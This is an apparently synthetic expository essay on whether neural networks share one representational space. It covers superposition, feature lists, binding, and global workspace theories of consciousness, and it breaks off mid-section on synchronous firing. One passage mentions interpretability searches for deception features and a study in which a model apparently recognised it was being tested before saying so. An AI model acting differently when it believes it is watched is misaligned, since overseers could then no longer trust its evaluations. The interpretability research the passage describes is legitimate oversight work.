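# Whether neural networks contain a single shared representational space

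## What it would mean for a network to have one shared space

### Units, vectors and features

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. It consists of layers of units, each of which holds one number at a time. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, using weights set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The numbers in one layer while the network processes an input form that layer's activation vector, and it often helps to picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit.

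A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate activation vector for each token position at every layer. With 50 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, that makes a grid of 50,000 vectors. Information moves up through the layers at each position, and a mechanism called attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. The claim that this grid contains a single shared representational space can mean at least five things, one of which is nearly certain while the others are open to real doubt.

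Part of the difficulty is that networks rarely give one unit one meaning. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) illustrates the alternatives with an example from Thorpe (1989), in which four shapes in four colours make sixteen possible items. A local code uses sixteen units, one for each item, such as red triangles. Eight units are enough if four stand for the colours and four for the shapes. Four are enough if each item gets its own on-off pattern, since four binary units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. People call both smaller codes distributed representations, meaning roughly that each item uses many units and each unit helps represent many items. The eight-unit code can handle a colour and shape that never occurred together in training. The four-unit code does not represent red separately, and it can represent only one item at a time, because two patterns switched on together look like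 another pattern. More generally, Olah argues that *m* on-off units can represent about *m* features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never combine, and that having more of one means having fewer of the other.

In the eight-unit code, "red" has its own unit, but most properties in a language model don't seem to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a feature (a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that this direction can involve many units. If feature *i* has direction *W*ᵢ and is present with strength *x*ᵢ, the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … over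 all the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a linear representation and illustrate it with the earlier finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The idea that networks represent features this way is still a working hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) disputes that a single direction is always enough to represent one.

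### Three features in two dimensions

In a plane, at most two directions can stand at right angles to each other, so one might expect two numbers to hold two features and no more. Superposition is the packing of more features than dimensions into one activation space, using directions that overlap. Take three features in a plane and point them 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad W_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\ 0.866), \qquad W_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -0.866)$$

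We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results), then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
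| first and second | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the scheme works perfectly. The other two features read −0.5, and the threshold removes this interference. When two are active, the readout identifies the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and leave the same vector as when no feature is active, so no readout could distinguish the two cases. Three features can therefore share this space, but it can't represent all three at once.

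Elhage and colleagues describe the same triangle by the direction it ignores. A map from three strengths to two numbers has to ignore some direction, and the triangle ignores (1, 1, 1), in which all three features rise together. If the features are equally important and equally rare, this is the best direction to ignore, because all three are rarely active at once. For example, if each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, all three coincide on one input in a million. Elhage and colleagues also measure the crowding by dividing the squared length of a feature's vector by the total overlap of all the features (itself included) with its direction. In the triangle this gives 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension, and the three together fill both available dimensions.

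Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense (active most of the time), it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more of them, and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. This requires a nonlinearity, because a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that width also matters. Narrow models represented only some of their features and left the rest with vectors close to zero, even though all the features were statistically alike, while wide models represented every feature.

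Whether large language models do the same is harder to establish, because nobody has the true list of their features to check against. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the matter as settled. It argues that researchers have recovered millions of features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activation vectors have orders of magnitude fewer entries than that, so the directions must be nearly orthogonal. If the recovered directions belong to the model and are not products of the search, there are too many for all of them to be exactly orthogonal. But they need not be nearly orthogonal, since a million directions could also bunch together in clusters. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that they partly do. It finds that related features point in related directions, for a fairly small set of features with human ratings to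 compare against. Some of the overlap that counts as interference in the toy models would then carry meaning.

### Five claims

In the triangle, three features share one space but cannot all appear in it. The phrase "one shared space" is evidently too coarse, so it helps to separate its meanings.

On the weakest reading, a shared space is a common medium, a single vector space that all components read from and write to. For a transformer this is true almost by construction. Each position has a residual stream, an activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and the additions only make sense because all the layers use vectors of the same length. One can check this in the architecture, without running the model.

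Each position has its own stream, so no single stream serves the whole network. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. The components also do their internal work in separate vectors. A pair of networks, one for images and one for text, would have no common medium if they exchanged only a final matching score.

A common code also requires the same content to have the same representation wherever it occurs in the network. Suppose every layer of a network uses the same two numbers at each position. A low layer stores "plural" in the first number, and a middle layer later clears it and stores "plural" in the second. A decoder fitted to the low layers would then miss "plural" in the higher layers, even though all the layers share the same two numbers. Real models show a version of this. The logit lens is a method that applies a model's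 final decoding step to vectors from its middle layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the logit lens gives uninterpretable output in earlier layers. The paper's own method, the Jacobian lens, uses a separate matrix for each layer to translate into the last layer's coordinates, and it recovers readable words at depths where the logit lens does not. This is a fairly mild failure of the common code, because one fixed translation per layer corrects much of the mismatch. A network that needed a new translation for every input would fail far more severely.

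Then there is the common list of features, the claim that one fixed set of features describes the network's activations on every input. Taken loosely it is trivial, because any *n* perpendicular axes describe every vector in *n* dimensions. It gets its content from two further demands, that only a few of the listed features be active at a time and that each of them mean something. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

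$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **x** is the activation vector, **b** a constant offset, the **d**ᵢ the listed directions and the *f*ᵢ(**x**) their strengths, nearly all of them zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors in this form, as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of such features or whether the list is a convenient description after the fact.

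A network could have a common code without having a common list. For example, it might assign each new character in a story an arbitrary label vector and use that vector for the character at every layer and position until the story ends. The code is common because the same content has the same vector throughout the story. But the next story's new characters get new labels, so no list compiled from earlier stories would contain them.

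Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, not just which features are present. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, describe a system with four features: square, triangle, top and bottom. A square above a triangle switches on all four, and so does a triangle above a square, so the active features don't show which shape is on top. Elhage and colleagues explicitly set this question aside in their account of superposition. A network can solve the binding problem without much unity. For example, a transformer can keep a red square at one position separate from a blue triangle at another by holding them in different vectors.

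The last and strongest claim is that the network has a global workspace, a limited store whose selected contents are broadcast, meaning made available to many processes at once. A network can bind features perfectly without having a workspace. In Thorpe's sixteen-unit code, every unit stands for a colour together with a shape, but if each unit is wired only to its own response, all sixteen items fit at the same time, none compete for entry, and none reaches more than one process. Every later layer can read the residual stream, but that alone does not make the stream a workspace, because it involves no selection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a workspace inside the stream, a small set of representations that the model can report and reason with and that accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. If that is right, the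 network's unity is limited, because most of what it represents lies outside the shared part.

Of the five claims, only the common medium follows from the architecture. The other four need experimental evidence. One of the main tools is the swap, which replaces one concept's direction in an activation with another's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
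|---|---|---|
| Common medium | Every component's output joins a vector that later components take as input | Components pass results to each other through private channels |
| Common code | A direction found at one layer, position or language works unchanged at another, as a readout or in a swap | The direction fails elsewhere until someone fits a translation |
| Common list of features | A list learned from one body of text describes new text just as sparsely and accurately, and repeated searches find the same list | New text needs new entries, or each search returns a different list |
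| Binding | Exchanging only the pairing information makes the model answer with the exchanged pairs | Activations are identical for both pairings, and the model confuses them |
| Global workspace | New items displace old ones, and a swap of one item changes the answers in many different tasks to match | Items do not compete, or each one serves a single task |

The answers matter to anyone who wants to read a network's states. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would support claims about everything a model does, such as the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain computations. Without a common list, a search for such features can miss anything unlisted. Reading only the workspace carries a similar risk. The Claude study found signs in the workspace that a model had recognised a test before it said so, but the study does not claim that all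 strategic reasoning passes through the workspace.

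## Whether the mind has one place where everything comes together

The idea of a global workspace comes from research on human consciousness, where it took shape in a dispute over whether the brain has a centre. Descartes thought the centre was the pineal gland, which sits on the brain's midline. He supposed that signals from the senses had to reach it before a person could be conscious of anything, and that the brain and the immaterial mind acted on each other there. Hardly any scientist now accepts the immaterial mind, but *Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) argues that many still assume a central place in the brain where the results of seeing, hearing and touching come together and become conscious by arriving. It calls this place the Cartesian Theater.

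### One spot that changes colour

The idea that everything comes together at one point works well at the scale of a fireworks display. You see a distant rocket burst before you hear it because light reaches you sooner than sound, and we can treat you as a single point. The idea works less well inside the head, because the brain takes longer to process light than sound. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel used people's reaction times to work out that the two effects cancel at a distance of about ten metres. But he was timing when people pressed a button. To find out when the light and the sound meet in experience, we would need to time their arrival at some point inside the brain, and the signal that reaches one area first may reach another area second.

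Dennett and Kinsbourne think that there is no such line. In their Multiple Drafts model, separate parts of the brain detect shape, colour and motion at slightly different times, and once one part has detected something, no central part has to detect it again. The results go wherever they are useful. Some affect what the person does, remembers or says, while others soon fade or are replaced by revised versions. The person may give different accounts if asked early or late, and neither account is definitive.

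Their main example is an illusion called colour phi. When two spots a short distance apart light up in quick succession, people see one spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and in 1976 Kolers and von Grünau tried it. When a green spot followed a red one, people reported a single spot that started red and abruptly turned green about halfway across. According to *The Logic of Appearance*, each flash lasts about 150 milliseconds and the gap about 50, so the green spot appears about 200 milliseconds after the red one. Even on the first trial, when nobody can know that green is coming, people report that the colour seems to change before the spot reaches the green position. The brain can only have worked out that change after the green light reached the eye.

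The brain might have done so in two obvious ways. On the account that Dennett and Kinsbourne call Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds the red spot back from consciousness until it has processed the green one, then inserts the motion and colour change and lets the finished sequence through. The person experiences a moving spot and remembers it correctly. On the Orwellian account, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the person first experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. A fraction of a second later, the brain replaces these memories with one of a moving spot, and the person sincerely reports an experience that never took place.

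### Does the illusion show that there is no centre?

Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument from these two accounts goes roughly like this:

1. If contents became conscious by arriving at one place, the brain would make each revision either before arrival or after it.
2. No evidence could show which of the two happened in colour phi.
3. If no evidence could show which happened, there is no fact about which happened.
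4. So contents do not become conscious by arriving at one place.

The first premise need not make the stronger claim that the order in which information arrives fixes the order in which things seem to happen. Dennett and Kinsbourne do attribute this claim to the Theater, but one of their own examples shows how a defender could do without it. In the example, Britain signs a treaty on day 1 and fights a battle overseas on day 15. A commander in Calcutta hears of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40. Because the letters bringing the news are dated, he can still tell that the treaty came first. A central place in the brain could likewise receive information about events in one order and represent the events as happening in another.

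The premise as listed requires only a definite moment of arrival, but this too is a substantial assumption. If entry into consciousness took a third of a second, the brain might revise a content halfway through its entry. Whether the revision came before or after entry would then have no answer, even if there were only one entrance. The argument is therefore much stronger against a centre with a sharp border than against one with a blurred border. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) accept the point about timing. They write that the distinction between the two accounts survives only if the onset of consciousness can be timed as accurately as the revisions.

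Reaction times do not clearly decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Suppose we ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press equally fast whether or not a green spot follows, and too fast to allow for a delay of 200 milliseconds. This seems to favour the Orwellian account, since people apparently respond to the red spot before the brain could have edited anything. But a Stalinesque theorist can answer that the brain triggered the press before the person was conscious of the red spot. Memories don't decide between the accounts either, because both predict the same memory. The same problem arises with metacontrast, in which a disc flashes briefly and a ring then appears closely around the place where the disc was. People report only the ring, but they guess better than chance whether there were two stimuli. Either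 the disc never became conscious, or it did and they forgot it at once.

This covers behaviour and memory, but perhaps not brain recordings. The commentator Clark suggested that scientists might still discover a functional property that every conscious content has and that begins at a definite time. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that nothing could justify treating such a property as the mark of consciousness, since people's reports fit both accounts. Their claim seems too strong. With a longer gap between the flashes, people report a still red spot, then a green one, and only afterwards a sense that the spot must have moved. If some brain signal reliably accompanied the still red spot in those trials, researchers could look for the same signal at the shorter gap. Scientists often calibrate an instrument where they can check it and then use it where they can't. The result would be indirect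 evidence, and it would require a signal with a sharp onset.

Several commentators, including Lycan and Van Gulick, objected that there might be a fact even if no evidence could ever decide the matter. It may be impossible to discover whether it rained on a particular rock a hundred million years ago, but either it rained or it didn't. Dennett and Kinsbourne answer with the example of the British Empire. Its representatives signed a truce with the United States on 24 December 1814, and its soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days later because the news had not reached them. Even if we knew the minute at which every official heard of the truce, there would be no answer to exactly when the Empire learned of it, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions. Unlike the question about the rain, this one could not be settled by any further information.

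This answer assumes that the brain, like the Empire, has no single minister who handles every decision. If the Empire had had one, the moment he read the letter would have answered the question. The argument was supposed to prove that the brain has no such minister, so colour phi does not refute the Theater by itself. The simpler and better reasons to reject the Theater are that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a general meeting place, and that an inner observer would need some mechanism for observing, which would raise the original problem again. For someone who accepts those reasons, colour phi illustrates a consequence, which is that some precise questions about when an experience began have no answer. The philosopher Ned Block would resist even this, because he holds that there is more to experience than the work a content does in the brain. On his view, there could be a further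 fact about the experience of the red spot that this work does not settle.

The illusion also may not concern consciousness in particular. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, built very small networks of model neurons and found a "ghost" response between the responses to two real stimuli. A recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) also showed the colour version without being trained to. They suggest that the illusion may come from the way sensory systems process signals over time. This fits Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that the brain needs no mechanism for inserting the missing frames. It also makes colour phi a poorer guide to when anything becomes conscious.

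### A broadcast without an audience

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain, without an inner observer, why people can think about only a few things at once but can put each of them to almost any use. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, quotes Baars's description of a "distributed society of specialists" that share a working memory and can all receive its contents. In 2001, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache turned this into a theory of the brain called the global neuronal workspace.

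If something in the kitchen begins to burn while you are reading a novel, one of many specialised modules in your brain identifies the smell. These modules work in parallel, and you are not conscious of most of their results. The workspace has limited capacity, so the smell has to compete with the novel for a place in it. Attention selects one of the competitors by amplifying it at the expense of the others. The last condition is broadcast, which makes the smell available to many processes at once, so that you can remember the pan, feel alarmed, call out to someone and get up. If the smoke only made you cough, your brain would have responded to it without broadcast. In Dehaene and Naccache's version, neurons with long-distance connections do the broadcasting, and they have to stay active for a minimum time.

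Defenders of the theory hold that the specialists are the broadcast's audience, so it needs no separate viewer. Dennett traces the idea to John McCarthy's 1959 comments on Pandemonium, an early computer model made of competing "demons". McCarthy suggested that what goes on within the demons might be the unconscious part of thought, and what they shout to each other the conscious part. Each demon knows much less than the whole person does, and a machine could do the work of the simplest ones, so no further mind is left to explain. Dehaene and Naccache add that a content's global availability *is* the conscious state, and that nothing further has to happen once the content is available. Jerry Fodor disagreed, writing that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge". Dennett thinks a theory that leaves somebody in charge only postpones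 the explanation.

Dennett's later view, which he calls "fame in the brain", comes very close to this. A content becomes conscious where it already is, by gaining influence over other processes, much as people become famous without travelling to a special location. He imagines a novelist, Jim, who is about to appear on a magazine cover and a popular television show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco. The world thinks of nothing else for a month, and Jim does not become famous. He had everything that normally leads to fame, but fame consists of the aftermath, and there was none. Dennett thinks consciousness also consists of its aftermath, so nothing could be conscious for a few milliseconds and have none of the usual effects.

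The main remaining disagreement is over whether the workspace has a sharp border. Baars and his colleague Fehling treated it as a system with a limited capacity, so that each item is either in it or out of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred to speak of a brain with a limited capacity to do certain things, which in doing them sets up "something rather like a Global Workspace". On the fame account, there is no exact moment at which the red spot became conscious, because influence comes in degrees. The account also has the odd consequence that whether you were conscious of something at noon may depend on what happens just after noon, as whether Jim was famous on Tuesday depended on what happened on Wednesday. Dennett is happy with this, but anyone who thinks that an experience is complete while it lasts will see it as a reason to look for a sharper border.

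### Looking for the border in the brain

The neuronal version of the theory proposes a measurable border. When a content enters the workspace, local activity is supposed to strengthen suddenly and spread through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. The theory's defenders call this ignition. *Emergent flow theory*, a paper that defends its own theory, mentions two signatures: the P3b, a late wave in electrical recordings from the scalp, and synchronised fast rhythms across frontal and parietal areas. But the P3b appears in experiments where people have to report what they saw, so researchers still dispute whether it goes with the seeing or the reporting.

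There is better evidence that consciousness affects what people can do with information. Dennett describes an experiment by Debner and Jacoby (1994), who flashed a word, masked it, and asked people to complete the beginning of a word with anything except the word just flashed. People could follow this instruction only when they were aware of the flashed word. When it appeared too briefly for that, they tended to choose the word they were supposed to avoid. The flashed word evidently influenced which words came to mind even when people couldn't use it to follow the rule, as one would expect if unconscious contents affect a few processes and conscious ones are available to many.

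Brain injuries and surgery separate the same abilities more sharply. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Split-brain patients have had an operation that cuts the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* recounts work from the 1950s to the 1970s showing that both groups could perform tasks in response to stimuli they did not consciously perceive. A split-brain patient may deny having seen an object shown on the left but still pick it out with the left hand, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere while the right hemisphere controls that hand. The denial shows that the content did not reach speech, but it doesn't show whether anything in the right hemisphere was conscious of the object. The finding is therefore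 equally consistent with two minds and with one mind aided by unconscious processing.

Jeannerod and his colleagues found a milder effect in healthy people, who begin to react to a stimulus at different times depending on whether they answer with the hand or the voice. Dennett and Kinsbourne take this as evidence against a single point of decision, though they concede that correcting a hand movement may just be easier than producing a word.

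### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, set out to test workspace theory against integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's intrinsic power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, a proponent of integrated information theory, were among its co-authors. The two sides agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

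Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported results from 256 participants in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, measured the magnetic fields produced by the brain in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures faced left, right or forwards. In each block, participants looked for two specific targets, such as one face and one object. The other two categories were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to doing the task.

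| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Best at the back, and adding prefrontal activity does not help |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Brief prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture |
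| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas and those specialised areas, throughout |

On the first question both theories did fairly well. A classifier using recordings from electrodes inside the skull could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the prefrontal signals to the others did not improve accuracy, which fits both theories, since a region that broadcasts information need not add to it. Activity at the back of the brain also clearly showed which direction a face pointed. In the prefrontal cortex, only the magnetic recordings did better than chance on direction, at 35% against 33%, and even that signal may have leaked in from other areas. The researchers found no prefrontal sign of which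 particular face or object a person was looking at.

Workspace theory did worst on the second question. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, although ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the analysis could detect the pattern. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than the theory predicts. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing second ignition as the most serious challenge to the theory, since a blank screen looks quite different from a face. A defender could say that people waiting for the next picture barely notice the blank, but would need separate evidence for this.

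Integrated information theory passed that test by the agreed criteria, with 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain staying active for as long as the picture was on screen. But information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while the face was still showing. The theory's main failure was on synchrony. Early visual areas and the specialised areas synchronised only briefly and at low frequencies, whereas the theory predicts lasting synchrony at high frequencies. Only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, which weakens this result. Workspace theory also failed on the agreed measure of synchrony, though a second, exploratory measure found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised areas at about the time the theory predicts.

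These tests concern where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change the location and keep the central idea. The study also used only pictures that people saw, so it cannot show what separates seen pictures from unseen ones. It did not record from single neurons, which may be easier in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in those animals.

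Still, the results make it harder to treat prefrontal ignition as the dividing line between conscious and unconscious processing. If what a person sees can change without a new ignition there, the absence of one doesn't show that the stationary red spot in colour phi never became conscious. And if the prefrontal cortex registers a face but not which way it is turned, the brain probably broadcasts only a summary of what the person sees, unless other areas broadcast the rest.

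## The binding problem, defined and measured

A network that represents a picture by adding up feature vectors has the same problem as the earlier system that could not tell a square above a triangle from a triangle above a square. Suppose the network has one vector for each colour and shape. A picture of a red square and a blue circle becomes red + square + blue + circle, and a picture of a red circle and a blue square becomes red + circle + blue + square. The two sums are equal, so nothing that reads the resulting vector can tell which picture it came from.

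The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It is a different problem from the superposition of three features in a plane, where the confusion comes from overlapping directions and a third dimension would remove it. Adding dimensions doesn't solve the catastrophe. If the four features have directions at right angles in four dimensions, we can read each of them perfectly, but both pictures still sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), so no decoder can recover which features were paired.

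### Multiplying before adding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors that belong together before adding anything up. His tensor product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). With colours as rows and shapes as columns, the two pictures become:

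$$\text{red square} + \text{blue circle} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{red circle} + \text{blue square} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

To find out which shape is red, we multiply the vector for red by the matrix, which picks out the top row. This gives (1, 0), or square, for the first picture and (0, 1), or circle, for the second.

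The colours don't have to be at right angles. If blue were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by red would return the square plus 0.6 of the circle, but multiplying by (1, −0.75) would return the square alone, because it gives 1 with red and 0 with blue. This method fails with three colours in a plane, because no vector except zero is at right angles to both of the other two. Packing therefore makes binding harder, though it doesn't cause the catastrophe.

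The main drawback is size. If colour and shape have 100 dimensions each, their product has 10,000, and a third property with 100 dimensions brings it to a million. Storing three separate matrices, one for each pair of properties, would take much less space, but it can bring the catastrophe back. Suppose a picture contains a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle, and a second picture reverses all four sizes. Every pairing of colour with shape, colour with size and shape with size occurs exactly once in each picture. All three matrices are the same for both pictures, so only the full three-way product distinguishes them.

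### Binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding without assuming any particular way of doing it. They describe each scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code *F* records whether each feature occurs anywhere in the scene, and the object code *O* records whether each possible object does. If *Z* is the network's representation of the scene, its binding information is the mutual information between *O* and *Z*:

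$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O\mid Z)$$

Here *H*(*O*) is our uncertainty about which objects are present before we look at *Z*, and *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains after. If our two pictures are equally likely, *H*(*O*) is one bit. The summed vector is the same for both pictures, so it carries 0 of 1 bit, while the tensor product differs between them and carries 1 of 1 bit.

A representation can score well on this measure without binding anything. Suppose each picture contains just one of the four possible objects, all equally likely. Then *H*(*O*) is two bits, and the summed code carries both of them, because with only one object there is nothing to mix up. Huang and colleagues therefore also give a conditional form, which measures what *Z* tells us about the objects once we know the features:

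$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction works because the objects in a scene determine its features, so the information *Z* carries about the features is part of the information it carries about the objects. For the single-object pictures, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. For our original pair, the features never vary, so *I*(*F*;*Z*) is zero and the scores stay at 0 and 1. The conditional form is closer to what people usually mean by binding.

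Even so, it measures only whether the pairing has survived, not whether the network has put it into a usable form. Huang and colleagues prove that processing cannot increase binding information, so the original pixels score at least as high as any layer of the network.

For a large network nobody can calculate *H*(*O*|*Z*) directly, so researchers estimate it with a probe, a separate small model trained to predict the objects from *Z*. The probe's average loss, in bits, equals *H*(*O*|*Z*) plus a penalty for the probe's mistakes. Since this penalty is never negative, subtracting the loss from *H*(*O*) tends to underestimate the binding information. For example, if a probe of the tensor code always gives the correct picture a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.15 bits, and we would estimate 0.85 bits of binding information instead of 1.

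The wrong kind of probe can miss the information entirely. Suppose a network stores the colour and shape of one object in its first two units and those of the other in its next two, in either order, writing 1 for red or square and 0 for blue or circle. The first picture, a red square and a blue circle, becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The second, a red circle and a blue square, becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pictures average to (½, ½, ½, ½), so a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the entries, does no better than guessing and recovers 0 bits. A probe that can multiply each colour by the shape stored with it recovers the whole bit. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in a real vision model, where a linear probe of one summary vector recovered 14.3% of the object information and a deeper probe recovered 48.5%.

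The conditional form can also make the opposite error and overestimate binding. We have to estimate *I*(*F*;*Z*) with a probe too, and if that probe is weak, we subtract too little. In the single-object example, a perfect object probe and a useless feature probe would give an estimate of two bits of binding when the true value is zero. A comparison between networks is therefore only convincing if the feature probe is as good as the object probe. And as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a probe shows what someone could decode from a representation, which may be more than the network uses.

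### Ways of keeping features together

The tensor product can bind red to a square only after something else has determined that they belong together. Greff and colleagues therefore divide the binding problem into segregation (splitting raw input into objects), representation (keeping the objects' features apart) and composition (using the objects in reasoning and action). In 2020 they attributed neural networks' failure to generalise as people do to an inability to bind flexibly. Later work found considerable binding in transformers that were not designed for it.

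An earlier program by Greff and colleagues, from 2015, segregates an image into objects by treating each object as a group of pixels that help to predict each other. A network trained to repair damaged pictures of single objects reconstructs the same image several times, once for each supposed object. The program assigns each pixel to the reconstruction that matches it best, then repeats the process, usually settling within ten rounds. On four of six sets of simple black-and-white pictures, its groupings scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Users had to tell the program how many groups to look for.

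Most of the other proposals concern representation.

| Proposal | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction units | A unit for every combination of features | The number of combinations explodes, and a new shape needs a new unit for every colour |
| Tensor products | Multiplication, and room for the result | Size multiplies with each added property |
| Synchronous firing | Precise timing, and something that can read it | Few groups fit into one cycle, and two objects may share a feature |
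| Slots | A separate store for each object, and a rule for filling the stores | Capacity is limited, and the rule may put the same object in two stores |
| Attention to one location | Time to visit each object, and a memory for the results | Objects overlap, or the scene disappears too soon |

With eight colours, eight shapes, eight sizes and eight positions, a network needs 32 units to represent the features separately but 4,096 to represent every combination. Tensor products need just as many if each feature has its own dimension. In the matrices above, for example, the top-left entry is a unit for red squares. Tensor products save space only when related features share dimensions, and then what the network learns about scarlet squares can also apply to crimson ones.

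Slots avoid the explosion by using the same format for every object, but each object still has to be assigned to a slot. General-purpose slots can hold anything, but if they all work identically, something has to stop them from all representing the same object. If each slot belongs to a place in the image, this problem disappears, but an object has to change slots when it moves. If each belongs to a category, the network can't represent two cats at once. Convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detectors all over an image, use location-based slots. Greff and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for edges but wasteful for something like a dog's face, which would need a detector everywhere.

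Human vision seems to have something like general-purpose slots. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes a limited set of "object files" that track things even when they are out of sight. If a ball rolls behind a box and something of a different colour emerges on the other side, people may still see one object that has changed, apparently because its continuous path keeps it assigned to the same file.

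### Synchronous firing

To solve this problem, von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that a neuron's firing rate would show how strongly a feature is present, and the exact timing of its spikes would show which object the feature belongs to. Neurons for red and square would fire together, and neurons for blue and circle would fire together at a different moment. The same neuron could join different groups at different times, so the brain would need no extra neurons for combinations.

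This works as a code. We can write each feature as an arrow whose length shows its strength and whose angle shows its timing. The first picture then has red and square at 0° and blue and circle at 90°, while the second has red and circle at 0° and blue and square at 90°. The four arrows therefore carry the full bit of binding information. Shared features are harder to represent, because if both objects are red and their timings are opposite, the two arrows for red cancel.

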